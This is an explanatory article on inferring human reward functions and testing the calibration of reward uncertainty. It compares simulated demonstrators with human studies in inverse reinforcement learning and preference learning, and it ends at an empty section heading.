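# Reward uncertainty tested on simulated demonstrators and on real people

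## What do experiments on reward uncertainty test?

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do or choose. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores states, actions or outcomes, and a machine can then try to maximise that score. The idea appeals to engineers because such rules are hard to write by hand. A driver, for example, can show how to merge onto a motorway far more easily than she can list the right penalties for delay, jerkiness and risk. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour or answers supply the evidence.

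A demonstrator's behaviour rarely settles which reward function produced it. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir present a four-state problem in which at least three quite different kinds of reward function explain the same behaviour. They conclude that the proper output is a probability distribution over reward functions. Such a distribution expresses a degree of confidence, which can be right or wrong. Experimenters have mostly checked it with simulated demonstrators, programs that act or answer according to a reward function the experimenter already knows. What such a check shows depends on what the experimenter compares with the truth, and papers differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

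### From choices to a reward

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a nearby prize worth 1 and a distant prize worth θ. An observer knows the value of the nearby prize but not θ, and sees the person choose the distant prize 15 times out of 20. What should the observer believe about θ?

Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer. Writing R for the reward function and D for the data,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

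P(R) is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing any choices. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of those choices if R were the true reward, and P(D) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The left-hand side is the reward posterior. Most of the difficulty sits in the likelihood, because the likelihood is a model of the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assumed someone who tries to maximise total reward and whose way of acting does not change over time. They made the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

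P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The steps count as independent, so the likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product over its steps. A chooser who follows this formula is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality parameter β (some papers write α or c) sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option: at β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows without limit the chooser stops making mistakes.

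The prize case has only one step, so the formula shrinks to

P(distant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(θ − 1))).

To use it the observer must assume a value for β, and the answer depends heavily on which. With a flat prior on θ, the 15 choices out of 20 give the following. (A 95% credible interval is a range to which the posterior assigns 95% probability.)

| Assumed β | Most likely θ | 95% credible interval for θ |
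|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.18 to 3.30 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.09 to 2.15 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.04 to 1.46 |

Every row fits the data equally well, because the choices depend only on the product β(θ − 1). In general, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Setting the nearby prize's value to 1 doesn't fix the unit, because the person never chooses between a prize and nothing, and so the choices depend only on the difference between the prizes' values.

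Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, since otherwise a loss measured in reward units could be any size. Once the scale is fixed, the value chosen for β is a factual claim about the demonstrator, and a wrong value shifts the whole interval.

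A person can also judge instead of act, by looking at two clips of a robot, or two answers from a language model, and picking the better one. The standard likelihood for such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is Boltzmann choice between two options, with β absorbed into the scale of r. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let r be the predicted reward summed over a clip one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that the rate of human error does not fall to zero as the difference between clips grows.

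*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes practical advantages of comparisons. Raters do not need to be able to perform the task themselves, and they judge the behaviour they want from the machine, which often differs from what they would demonstrate.

### Two ways to state uncertainty

An observer can compute the posterior directly when only one number is unknown, but this is impractical when each of 64 grid cells has its own reward. The usual method is then Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from an arbitrary reward function and repeatedly proposes a small random change. The algorithm scores the old and new versions by prior times likelihood. It always accepts the new version if it scores higher, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. After many steps, the visited reward functions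 form a sample from the posterior, and the middle 95% of the sampled values for a cell give its credible interval.

Each proposed reward requires solving the planning problem again to obtain Q, which takes a lot of computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) presents a sampler, ValueWalk, that instead proposes values of Q and derives the reward from them, which takes much less computation.

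Large neural networks require cruder estimates of uncertainty. A single reward model fitted to comparisons gives one score per answer and no uncertainty, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for language-model rewards, says the most common remedy is an ensemble. Researchers train several reward models from different random starting points, sometimes on resampled training data, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used this method to choose which clips to show their raters, and called it "a crude approximation". *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explicitly treats the ensemble as an approximation of the reward posterior, and also tries dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each pass.

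The width of a posterior follows from its prior and likelihood, so it has a definite meaning if both are right. The spread of an ensemble depends partly on how its members came to differ, and some of it can be meaningless. Adding a constant to every reward does not change how well a Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons, so two members can agree about every pair of answers and still give very different scores. *RewardUQ* uses a penalty that keeps scores centred near zero for this reason.

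### Three targets of calibration

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often statements made with that confidence turn out to be true. Reward inference involves at least three statements to check.

One test concerns the reward itself and measures coverage, which is how often intervals of a stated probability contain the true value over many repetitions. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) requires coverage to match the nominal level "over the prior predictive distribution". In practice, the experimenter draws a reward from the prior, generates data from it, computes the interval, and repeats. The guarantee therefore holds on average over rewards drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for a particular demonstrator. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells,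 each with five short demonstrations. A 90% interval contained the cell's true reward 88.8% of the time with ValueWalk, 90.1% with their own faster approximation, QVIRL, and 52.1% with an older approximation called AVRIL.

A user may care less about the reward than about what happens when a machine acts on it. Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one under the true reward. Brown and Niekum bound it by computing a policy's regret under each sampled reward and taking a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th, with a margin for the finite number of samples. The bound is valid if the true regret exceeds it no more often than stated. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide regret by the difference in value between the best policy and a random one, so a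 user can set a threshold as a percentage.

Both papers define accuracy as the share of trials in which the bound exceeded the true regret. A uselessly high bound would score perfectly, so both also report how far the bound exceeds the true regret.

Coverage and regret bounds are matters of reward calibration. Predictive calibration concerns the person's choices: among all the occasions on which a model gives an option a 70% chance, does the person take it 70% of the time? A reliability diagram plots the answer, with predicted probability along one axis, observed frequency along the other, and perfect calibration on the diagonal. The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it, one sorts n predictions into bins and computes

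ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |observed accuracy − average confidence|.

If 60 predictions made at 70% confidence come true 75% of the time, and 40 made at 90% come true 80% of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. *RewardUQ* found values below 0.1 for the reward models whose calibration it plotted. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* also reports an "ECE", but uses the term for errors in parameter coverage. Predictive calibration is by far the easiest target to test on people, because it requires only their choices, not their true reward.

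In the prize case, an analyst can predict a person's choices accurately and still be wrong about her reward. Suppose the distant prize is really worth 2.1 to her and her β is 1, so that she takes it three times in four. An analyst who assumes β = 5 will also predict that she takes it three times in four, so the predictive calibration is excellent. But the analyst's interval for θ runs from 1.04 to 1.46, which excludes 2.1, and more data would only narrow it around 1.22.

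The regret bound for the policy "always fetch the distant prize" is still correct despite the error. The posterior puts less than 1% probability on θ below 1, so the 95% bound is zero, and the true regret is also zero. If a third prize worth 1.8 is added, a machine acting on the analyst's posterior switches to it. The 95% bound is again zero, but the person loses 0.3 every time. The same posterior can therefore give a correct regret bound for one decision and a wrong one for another.

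In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of text summaries and found that the averaged predictions were well calibrated against human labels. They also tested whether the models in an ensemble disagreed more where its predictions were less accurate. This required known answer probabilities, so they trained one model on all the human data and sampled new labels from it. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was at most 0.36, so disagreement was a poor guide to where the predictions were wrong.

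### Perfect and noisy simulators

Researchers use simulation partly to save human time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and a single training run used between half an hour and five hours of their time. Brown and Niekum needed 200 random worlds, each with its own true reward, to estimate how often their bounds held. The more basic reason is that nobody can look up a person's reward function, which is a problem for any human study of reward calibration. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give both reasons for using simulated teachers in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons, but their scores are the true returns of the trained agents, which measure policy performance and not calibration.

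Two quite different programs go by the name of simulated demonstrator. An oracle always picks whatever scores higher under the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human raters, and Trinh and colleagues had theirs supply optimal actions. A Boltzmann-rational simulator samples its choices from the formula, mistakes included. Bajgar and colleagues set β = 2 in their gridworlds, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) draws its synthetic comparisons from the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward plugged in. *B-Pref* offers both kinds, with β infinite for the oracle and β = 1 for the noisy teacher. (The "oracle" of Gleave and Irving is neither: it is the trained model from which they sampled labels.)

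The difference matters for calibration because a demonstrator's mistakes provide information about the size of the reward. An oracle takes the distant prize 20 times out of 20 whether θ is 1.01, 1.5 or 10, so its choices show only that θ is above 1. A Boltzmann-rational simulator with β = 2 takes the distant prize about 73% of the time when θ is 1.5 and 98% of the time when θ is 3, so an analyst can estimate θ from the frequency. An analyst who assumes β = 2 and watches an oracle will read its perfect record as evidence for a very large θ, and only the prior will limit the estimate.

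Brown and Niekum found the opposite mismatch. Their noisy demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. When they set the parameter to 50, which assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bounds often fell below the true regret. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that almost always held. No such mismatch can arise when the simulator samples from the same formula that the method inverts, with the same β, so good coverage is then largely a test of the computation.

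## Why do calibration results look good with simulated demonstrators?

If an experimenter draws the true reward from a method's prior and the simulated demonstrations from its likelihood, the 95% intervals of an exact posterior will contain the true reward in 95% of trials on average. This follows from probability theory, so it holds no matter how badly the likelihood describes real people.

The proof is short. In each trial the experimenter draws a true reward R* from the prior, and a simulated demonstrator then produces data D from the likelihood. The probability of any particular pair is

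P(R*) × P(D | R*) = P(D) × P(R* | D).

The right-hand side shows that, once D is fixed, the true reward has exactly the posterior as its distribution. The method reports an interval C(D) that holds 95% of the posterior probability, so

P(R* lies in C(D) | D) = 0.95

for every possible D. Averaging over data sets leaves 0.95. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, put the same point in terms of samples: given the data, the true value and a draw from the posterior have the same distribution.

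The proof makes no assumption about how real people choose, so it applies even to a method that assumes demonstrators tend to choose whatever is worth less (β = −1 in the Boltzmann formula). If the simulated demonstrators also choose that way, the method's 95% intervals have perfect coverage. But real people mostly take the better prize, so the method would get the sign of every one of their preferences wrong.

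### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians use the identity to test software. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard procedure. Each trial draws a true value from the prior, simulates a data set from it, runs the algorithm to get L posterior draws, and counts how many of those draws fall below the true value. If the algorithm is correct, the true value has the same distribution as the draws, so the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L. A histogram of the counts over many trials should then be flat, and testing for flatness amounts to checking intervals of many widths at once.

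The shape of an uneven histogram shows how the posteriors are wrong. If they are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the draws and the histogram is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased ones make the histogram tilt to one side. Talts and colleagues ran most of their examples with 10,000 simulated data sets and 100 draws from each posterior. The test showed that a popular fast approximation badly underestimated the slope in a simple linear regression. It also showed that a sampler gave biased results on a hierarchical model. The bias disappeared when they wrote the same model in a different form.

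This kind of test can therefore find coding errors, poor sampling and bad approximations. For example, AVRIL's 90% intervals had only 52.1% coverage, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned its main setting in its favour on separate worlds. They attribute the low coverage to AVRIL's design, which keeps a single estimate of the action values Q and ties the reward to it, so that most of the uncertainty disappears.

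The test cannot detect a wrong model of people. Talts and colleagues describe the calibration it establishes as "limited exclusively to the computational aspect of our analysis", and recommend separate checks of the model against real data. A newer variant by Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), *Posterior SBC*, checks the computation for the observed data set instead of for the whole range of the prior. It still simulates from the assumed model, so it cannot detect a wrong model of the demonstrator either.

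An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior will also pass the ordinary test, because the true values are drawn from the prior. Modrák and colleagues show that the test can detect this failure if the experimenter also ranks a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood.

This problem is especially likely in reward inference, because a few demonstrations leave many rewards almost unconstrained. In the gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues, the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. The average log density of the true reward, which is higher when the posterior puts more probability near the truth, was −2.43 for ValueWalk and −2.44 for QVIRL. The prior alone, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, would score about −2.52 per cell and also have 90% coverage. The demonstrations therefore added little, and most of the good coverage in this test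 comes from the prior. AVRIL's posterior reverts to the prior when its main setting is too low, so with that setting it would also have had good coverage. The paper sensibly reports the log density and the distance from ValueWalk's posterior alongside the coverage.

### How the guarantee breaks

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to statistical practice, points out that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior. In the simplest case, a reward has a standard normal prior and the observer sees it once with standard normal noise. The exact 95% interval is half the observed value, plus or minus 1.39, but for a single true reward its coverage can be far from 95%.

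| True reward | Coverage of the exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 41.0% |

These figures average 95% when weighted by the prior. Testing a single hand-picked reward can make a correct method look too cautious or badly overconfident, depending on which reward is chosen. With real people, the identity would hold across a population only if the prior matched the spread of their rewards and the likelihood matched their behaviour.

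In this example, coverage changes predictably when the prior differs from the rewards tested. It falls to 78% if the true rewards have twice the prior's standard deviation and rises to 98.7% if they have half. Talts and colleagues deliberately produced the first kind of error by drawing regression slopes with a standard deviation of 10 and fitting them with a prior whose standard deviation was 1. The computation was sound, but they still got the U-shaped histogram that indicates overconfidence.

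Replacing a Boltzmann chooser with an oracle also breaks the guarantee. In a version of the two-prize example, the distant prize is equally likely to be worth anything from −2 to 4, and the observer assumes β = 2 and sees 20 choices. If an oracle takes the distant prize all 20 times, the observer's 95% interval runs from 2.16 to 3.97, whether the prize is worth 1.1 or 3.9. Averaged over the prior, the interval contains the true value about 60% of the time, and nearly all the misses exaggerate the difference between the prizes. But the observer always correctly infers which prize is better, so a regret bound for choosing between these two would still hold.

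The reverse mismatch, in which the method treats a noisy demonstrator as nearly perfect, is more dangerous for regret. It made the bounds too low in Brown and Niekum's experiment with random actions.

No comparable identity exists for an ensemble, because its members are separate fits to the data and not draws from a posterior. In the prize case the likelihood has at most one peak. With 15 choices out of 20, models trained on the same choices from different starting points all reach the same θ, so the "interval" has no width. Resampling the choices for each member restores some spread, but not when all 20 choices are identical, because every resample is then the same. Large neural networks have many solutions that fit about equally well, so their ensembles do disagree. Experimenters have to measure case by case whether they disagree too much or too little, because theory does not settle it.

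### An early test of regret bounds

Brown and Niekum applied the same kind of reasoning to regret. Each of their 200 random worlds was a 9 × 9 grid with eight types of terrain, in which 30% of moves slipped sideways. Their prior was uniform over a set of reward weights, and they drew the true weights at random from that set. The demonstrator acted optimally for 100 steps at a time, and they set β = 100 in the likelihood, which describes someone who almost never errs. The simulator therefore matched the model closely, though not exactly.

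In one comparison they bounded the regret of policies learned by an older imitation algorithm. The 95th-percentile bound held in 98% of trials, and the 99th-percentile bound held in all of them. The bounds were also tight enough to be useful. The 95th-percentile bound exceeded the true regret by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and only 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what theirs gave after one.

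With 200 worlds, the standard error on a true rate of 95% is about 1.5 percentage points, so at 98% the bounds appear slightly cautious, as expected from their built-in margin. Brown and Niekum also tested policies they had deliberately corrupted in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, only the 99th-percentile bound kept its accuracy as the policies got worse, but with nine, accuracy stayed above 95% even for the worst policies.

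They deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because common pairs dominated the likelihood. This loses little with an oracle, whose repeated choices add no new information, but it would lose more with people. If a person turns left nine times and right once in the same state, the counts are evidence of how much better left is. After the deletion, those choices look the same as an even split.

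### Who demonstrates in recent papers?

The August 2026 paper on QVIRL shows how closely simulated demonstrators can match the model's assumptions. In the gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues gave the method the β that had generated the demonstrations and, as its prior, the normal distribution that had generated the rewards. For a lunar-landing task, a motorway simulator and two Atari games, the demonstrators were trained agents that chose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to their own learned action values. The paper uses no human data.

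Even in simulation, the prior does not quite match how the worlds were generated. After drawing the rewards, the experimenters made the best tenth of the cells terminal, so each world's layout carries information about the rewards that the prior leaves out. This might explain why the coverage of ValueWalk, which is supposed to sample the exact posterior, fell three standard errors short of its target.

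The paper does include one experiment with a deliberate mismatch in β, the demonstrator's rationality. The experimenters tested every combination of four true values of β and the same four assumed values, over 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality did less harm than overestimating it, and even helped when there was little data. But they measured the probability the learner gave to the best action, so the experiment closest to the difficulty with real people has no coverage figures.

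Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) follow the same pattern in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They choose which demonstrations to request to reach a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its regret is below a threshold with high probability. They prove a limit on the expected number of requests, but they assume that β is known and calculate the probability from the posterior, so the guarantee is wrong if the posterior is wrong about a person. They tested the method with simulated experts on 16 random instances of each type of gridworld.

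*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) studies demonstrations pooled from experts with different aims. The researchers set the true rewards by hand, for example making one type of expert seek red objects and avoid blue ones, so the identity would not apply even if they had measured coverage. They chose gridworlds partly because the true rewards are known there, and they leave real driving and robot data to future work. Their method sorted 20 demonstrations from two types of expert perfectly. It did much worse with three types, because experts with different aims behaved similarly in the grids, so their demonstrations gave little evidence of which rewards they had.

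In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues also checked the computation by comparing their samples with those from Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm. They found no significant difference for any of the nine cells of a small grid. This is good evidence that both samplers compute the same posterior, but it doesn't test whether that posterior would be right about a person.

Some related work does use human data. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) drove a simulated car themselves with a keyboard. They had no true reward to compare with, so the experiment could only show in which situations the method would ask for help. They tested their bound on a table-setting task with synthetic rewards and demonstrations. Over 100 trials, the average bound was higher than the average worst placement error.

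Two 2026 studies of robot learning from comparisons used an assigned reward, meaning that the experimenter chose a goal and asked participants to pursue it, so the true reward was known. In *CRED* (2026), the task instructions given to 25 people defined the true reward, and the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97 on a tabletop task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gave participants four objectives for a robot carrying coffee, such as keeping the mug upright, and sampled the posterior again after each answer. The second study therefore had a known reward and a posterior from real answers, which is most of what a coverage test needs. But its main outcomes were normalised reward and participants' ratings, and intervals can be far too narrow even when the correlation or the reward is high.

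### The case for simulation

There is a strong case for matched simulation as a first step, because it tests the approximation separately from the model of people. If AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true value only half the time in a study of people, a researcher could not tell whether the approximation or the model of people was at fault. The simulated test shows that the approximation fails even when every assumption is true. If a method passes that test and later fails on people, the failure points to the prior or the likelihood. A method could fail in simulation and still have good coverage on people if an approximation that is too wide offset a model that is too confident, but there would be no reason to expect these errors to cancel out on the next task.

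Controlled experiments on misspecification also require known rewards. Brown and Niekum could tell that some of their bounds were too low only because they knew the true regret in every world. In simulation, an experimenter can vary one error at a time and repeat each setting hundreds of times, which is hardly possible with volunteers. Simulated teachers with built-in errors, such as those in *B-Pref*, allow the same kind of experiment with comparisons. Brown and colleagues say their synthetic table-setting data allowed rigorous testing without anyone having to move the objects for each query.

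The weakness of controlled misspecification is that the experimenter chooses the errors. A demonstrator that acts at random 20% of the time makes independent mistakes that are equally likely at every step. A person who misunderstands the task, or always avoids the same awkward movement, keeps repeating the same mistake, and a bound that holds despite independent mistakes may not hold when they are repeated this way.

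## What changes when people give the demonstrations?

Trinh and colleagues tested the same regret bound with simulated and human demonstrators. In simulation, they compared the bound with the true regret and found it almost always correct. With people, they reported how many demonstrations the robot needed and how highly participants rated the result, but not whether the bound held. Other studies with human demonstrations have a similar gap. People in those studies did depart from the assumed model in several ways, at least one of which should make the stated confidence too low.

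### One bound, two kinds of demonstrator

The robot receives demonstrations one at a time and uses the bound to decide when it has seen enough. In the simpler tasks, each demonstration is a single state and the action to take there. Trinh and colleagues let the robot stop once it is 95% confident that its policy, its rule for what to do in every state, has low regret. They normalise regret so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random.

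The robot's policy is the best one for the most probable reward function. The robot bounds its regret as Brown and Niekum did. It calculates the policy's regret under each sampled reward function and takes a high percentile, which Trinh and colleagues call the value-at-risk. With 1,000 regrets sorted from lowest to highest, the 95% value-at-risk would be about the 950th, but the robot takes the 961st. This allows for chance variation in the samples, but not for a wrong model of the demonstrator. If the 961st regret is no higher than the user's threshold, the robot stops.

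The first simulated test used 5 × 5 gridworlds and a demonstrator that gave an optimal action in randomly chosen states. Bounds on regret at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence were correct in almost every world. After five or six demonstrations, both the bounds and their excess over the true regret were close to zero. Part of this success was easy to achieve, because the true regret is zero once the robot has found an optimal policy, so no bound can be too low.

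Trinh and colleagues then tested the robot's stopping decision in a gridworld, a driving task, a lunar-landing game and a task with a lava pit to avoid. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if the robot always stops at the right time and lower if it stops too early or too late. In the gridworld and driving tasks, the score was near 1 at every threshold.

In tests that varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations, the robot's decisions stayed more than 95% accurate until that share reached around 30%. The rate of false positives, where the robot stops although its regret is still above the threshold, rose faster but stayed below 5% until the share reached around 20%. False positives are the more dangerous error because the robot then confidently acts on a bad policy.

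In the human study, 11 participants each taught the robot six times, using the regret bound and two simpler stopping rules in both the gridworld and the driving task. One simpler rule ended the teaching when the policy had stayed the same for three demonstrations in a row. The other set aside every fifth demonstration and ended the teaching when the policy agreed with all the demonstrations set aside. In the gridworld, participants saw a reward for each tile colour. For the driving task, they wrote their own weights for the three lanes, collisions and patches of dirt.

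With the regret bound and a threshold of 0.3, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% of the gridworld states and 25% of the driving states, compared with 45% to 69% under the simpler rules. It needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than it had with the same rule in simulation. Participants rated the learned policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5 on average. Average ratings for the simpler rules ranged from 3.00 to 4.00, but the differences were not statistically significant.

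On average, 14% of the gridworld demonstrations and 8% of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal. Simulated noise at those levels had done little harm, but this is only mildly reassuring because people may repeat the same mistakes. The driving figure is also hard to interpret because participants wrote the rewards they were following. They may have made mistakes in their demonstrations, or the rewards may not have expressed what they wanted. If the rewards didn't, even the "true" reward in a calibration test would be wrong.

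Trinh and colleagues conclude that their method still accurately detected when it had enough demonstrations. But they report no true regrets, bounds or F1 scores for the human sessions, so the paper has no coverage figure for people. They could have computed one, because they knew each participant's reward weights and the environment. With two tasks per person, they would have had at most 22 bounds to check, enough for only a rough estimate. Participants' ratings are a poor substitute, because a participant reviewing a policy can easily miss an action that loses a lot of reward in a state she isn't thinking about.

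The stopping rule makes such a check more important. The robot recalculates the bound after every demonstration and stops the first time it is low enough. This does no harm if the model is right, because an exact posterior is then correct for every possible data set. If the model is wrong, the robot tends to stop when the bound is unusually low, which is also when the bound is most likely to be too low.

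### Why did people need fewer demonstrations?

Trinh and colleagues suggest that their participants chose highly informative demonstrations, whereas the simulator chose states at random. That is plausible, but the saving looks large for this explanation alone. In a separate simulated experiment, they let the robot request demonstrations in the state where its possible loss was greatest, which saved only about 13%. A posterior that narrowed too quickly would also have ended the teaching early. The bound was probably safe if people were teaching well, but probably not if the posterior narrowed too quickly. The paper doesn't report the regrets, which would help to show which happened.

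There is good evidence that people teach this way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked 59 people to move through a small grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and earned a bonus that depended on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that best ruled out the other goals. People who were showing did so on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the goal.

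In a second experiment, with 58 people, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it made detours across several safe colours, and some looped back and forth over them. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. It recovered the tile values more accurately from the demonstrators' routes. The algorithm returned a single best estimate, so the experiment measured its accuracy but not its confidence.

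*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example of how teaching could affect calibration. A robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person choose between the grass and the pavement. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who is just trying to reach her destination, is equally likely to pick either surface. A "pedagogic" person always picks the grass, to teach the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

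Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed, and then sees the person use the pavement. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to 1/3 if the robot assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic.

| Person | Robot's assumption | Stated probability that grass is allowed | How often it is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1/3 | 0 |
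| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 |

A robot is too unsure if it takes a teacher's demonstrations literally, as if the teacher were only doing the task. If it mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher, it is certain and wrong a third of the time. The standard Boltzmann likelihood takes demonstrations literally, so if people depart from it only by teaching well, credible intervals should be wider than necessary and regret bounds should be conservative.

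Milli and Dragan proved a general version of this asymmetry for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. A literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof assumes only that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it is designed for, and that a person who teaches improves on her literal behaviour.

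They then tested the idea on the tile data of Ho and colleagues. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions, and the experimenters knew which one each participant had. The robot computed a posterior over the eight and guessed the most probable. The literal robot paired with pedagogic participants was significantly more accurate than the pedagogic robot paired with literal ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do best when people are teaching, but in that case it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly.

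This happened even though the pedagogic model had been tuned to human data and predicted people's actions fairly well. Milli and Dragan attribute it to variation in how much people teach, which their theory implies hurts the pedagogic robot more. Estimating how much each person taught made no difference. They conclude that a model that predicts people better does not necessarily infer their rewards better, and this is a good reason not to accept predictive calibration as a substitute for reward calibration.

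### Predicting players whose goal is known

People also depart from the model out of habit, which is less helpful than departing from it to teach. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, studied habit in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game's goal is clear, so they gave several models the reward instead of inferring it, and tested how well each predicted real players' next actions.

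The usual Boltzmann-rational model assigns higher probability to sequences of actions that earn more reward. Once the current state is known, its predictions don't depend on what the player did before. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter with three routes to work, of which B is the shortest. If she takes route A four days in a row, the model still predicts B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each trip on route A as an independent random error.

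Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, assumes that people choose a whole policy and then stick to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward it can be expected to earn. The model starts with a distribution that favours good policies. Every observed action raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it, and the next prediction is an average over the updated distribution. After four days of route A, most of the probability is on policies that take route A. In effect, the model learns a person's habits while it watches.

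There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn strings of random numbers into policies, rewarding it for policies that were both good and varied. They then sampled 50,000 policies, had each play the game, and trained a second network on the results to predict the next action from everything that came before, all without human data.

The models were tested on recorded games between two people, each lasting about three minutes, in three kitchen layouts. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted actions no better than random guessing in all three. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained directly on other people's games.

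Two details weaken the comparison somewhat. Players stood still in most time steps, so a model can score well by predicting that they will do nothing. With those steps removed, the Boltzmann-rational model did better, though it still trailed the other two. Laidlaw and Dragan also set β to 10 for both Boltzmann models instead of fitting it to the players, and a fitted value might have helped.

Even so, the result matters for inferring an unknown reward, because inference uses the same likelihood to judge candidate rewards from the player's actions. A Boltzmann-rational player who valued every outcome equally would act at random. So if the true reward predicts actions no better than random guessing, the data give the observer no reason to prefer it to indifference. A wrong reward, such as one for standing still, might well fit better than either. Because the likelihood counts around 1,200 steps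 per game as separate evidence, the observer could become very confident in that wrong reward.

Laidlaw and Dragan say that inferring the correct reward would be impossible in such a case, which is slightly too strong. An observer choosing between a few candidate goals may still pick the true one if it fits the demonstrations badly, as long as the others fit worse. But the observer's confidence depends on how much better the chosen goal fits, so the confidence can be wrong even when the best guess is right. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave this to future work, so the paper contains no reward posterior to check for calibration.

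Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, relaxed a different assumption. Standard methods assume that people take all future rewards into account, but their method lets the number of steps people look ahead vary with the situation. Unlike Laidlaw and Dragan, they inferred the reward from people's behaviour. On rounds held back from training, the model's top prediction matched the player's action 64.7% of the time in a road-crossing game with 52 players, compared with 54.9% for the standard method. In a driving game with 47 players, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

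The new method made better predictions than the standard method, but it inferred a consistent reward. The improvement therefore came mainly from the changed model of planning, and the better predictions provide little evidence about whether either reward was right.

### Sorting good games from bad

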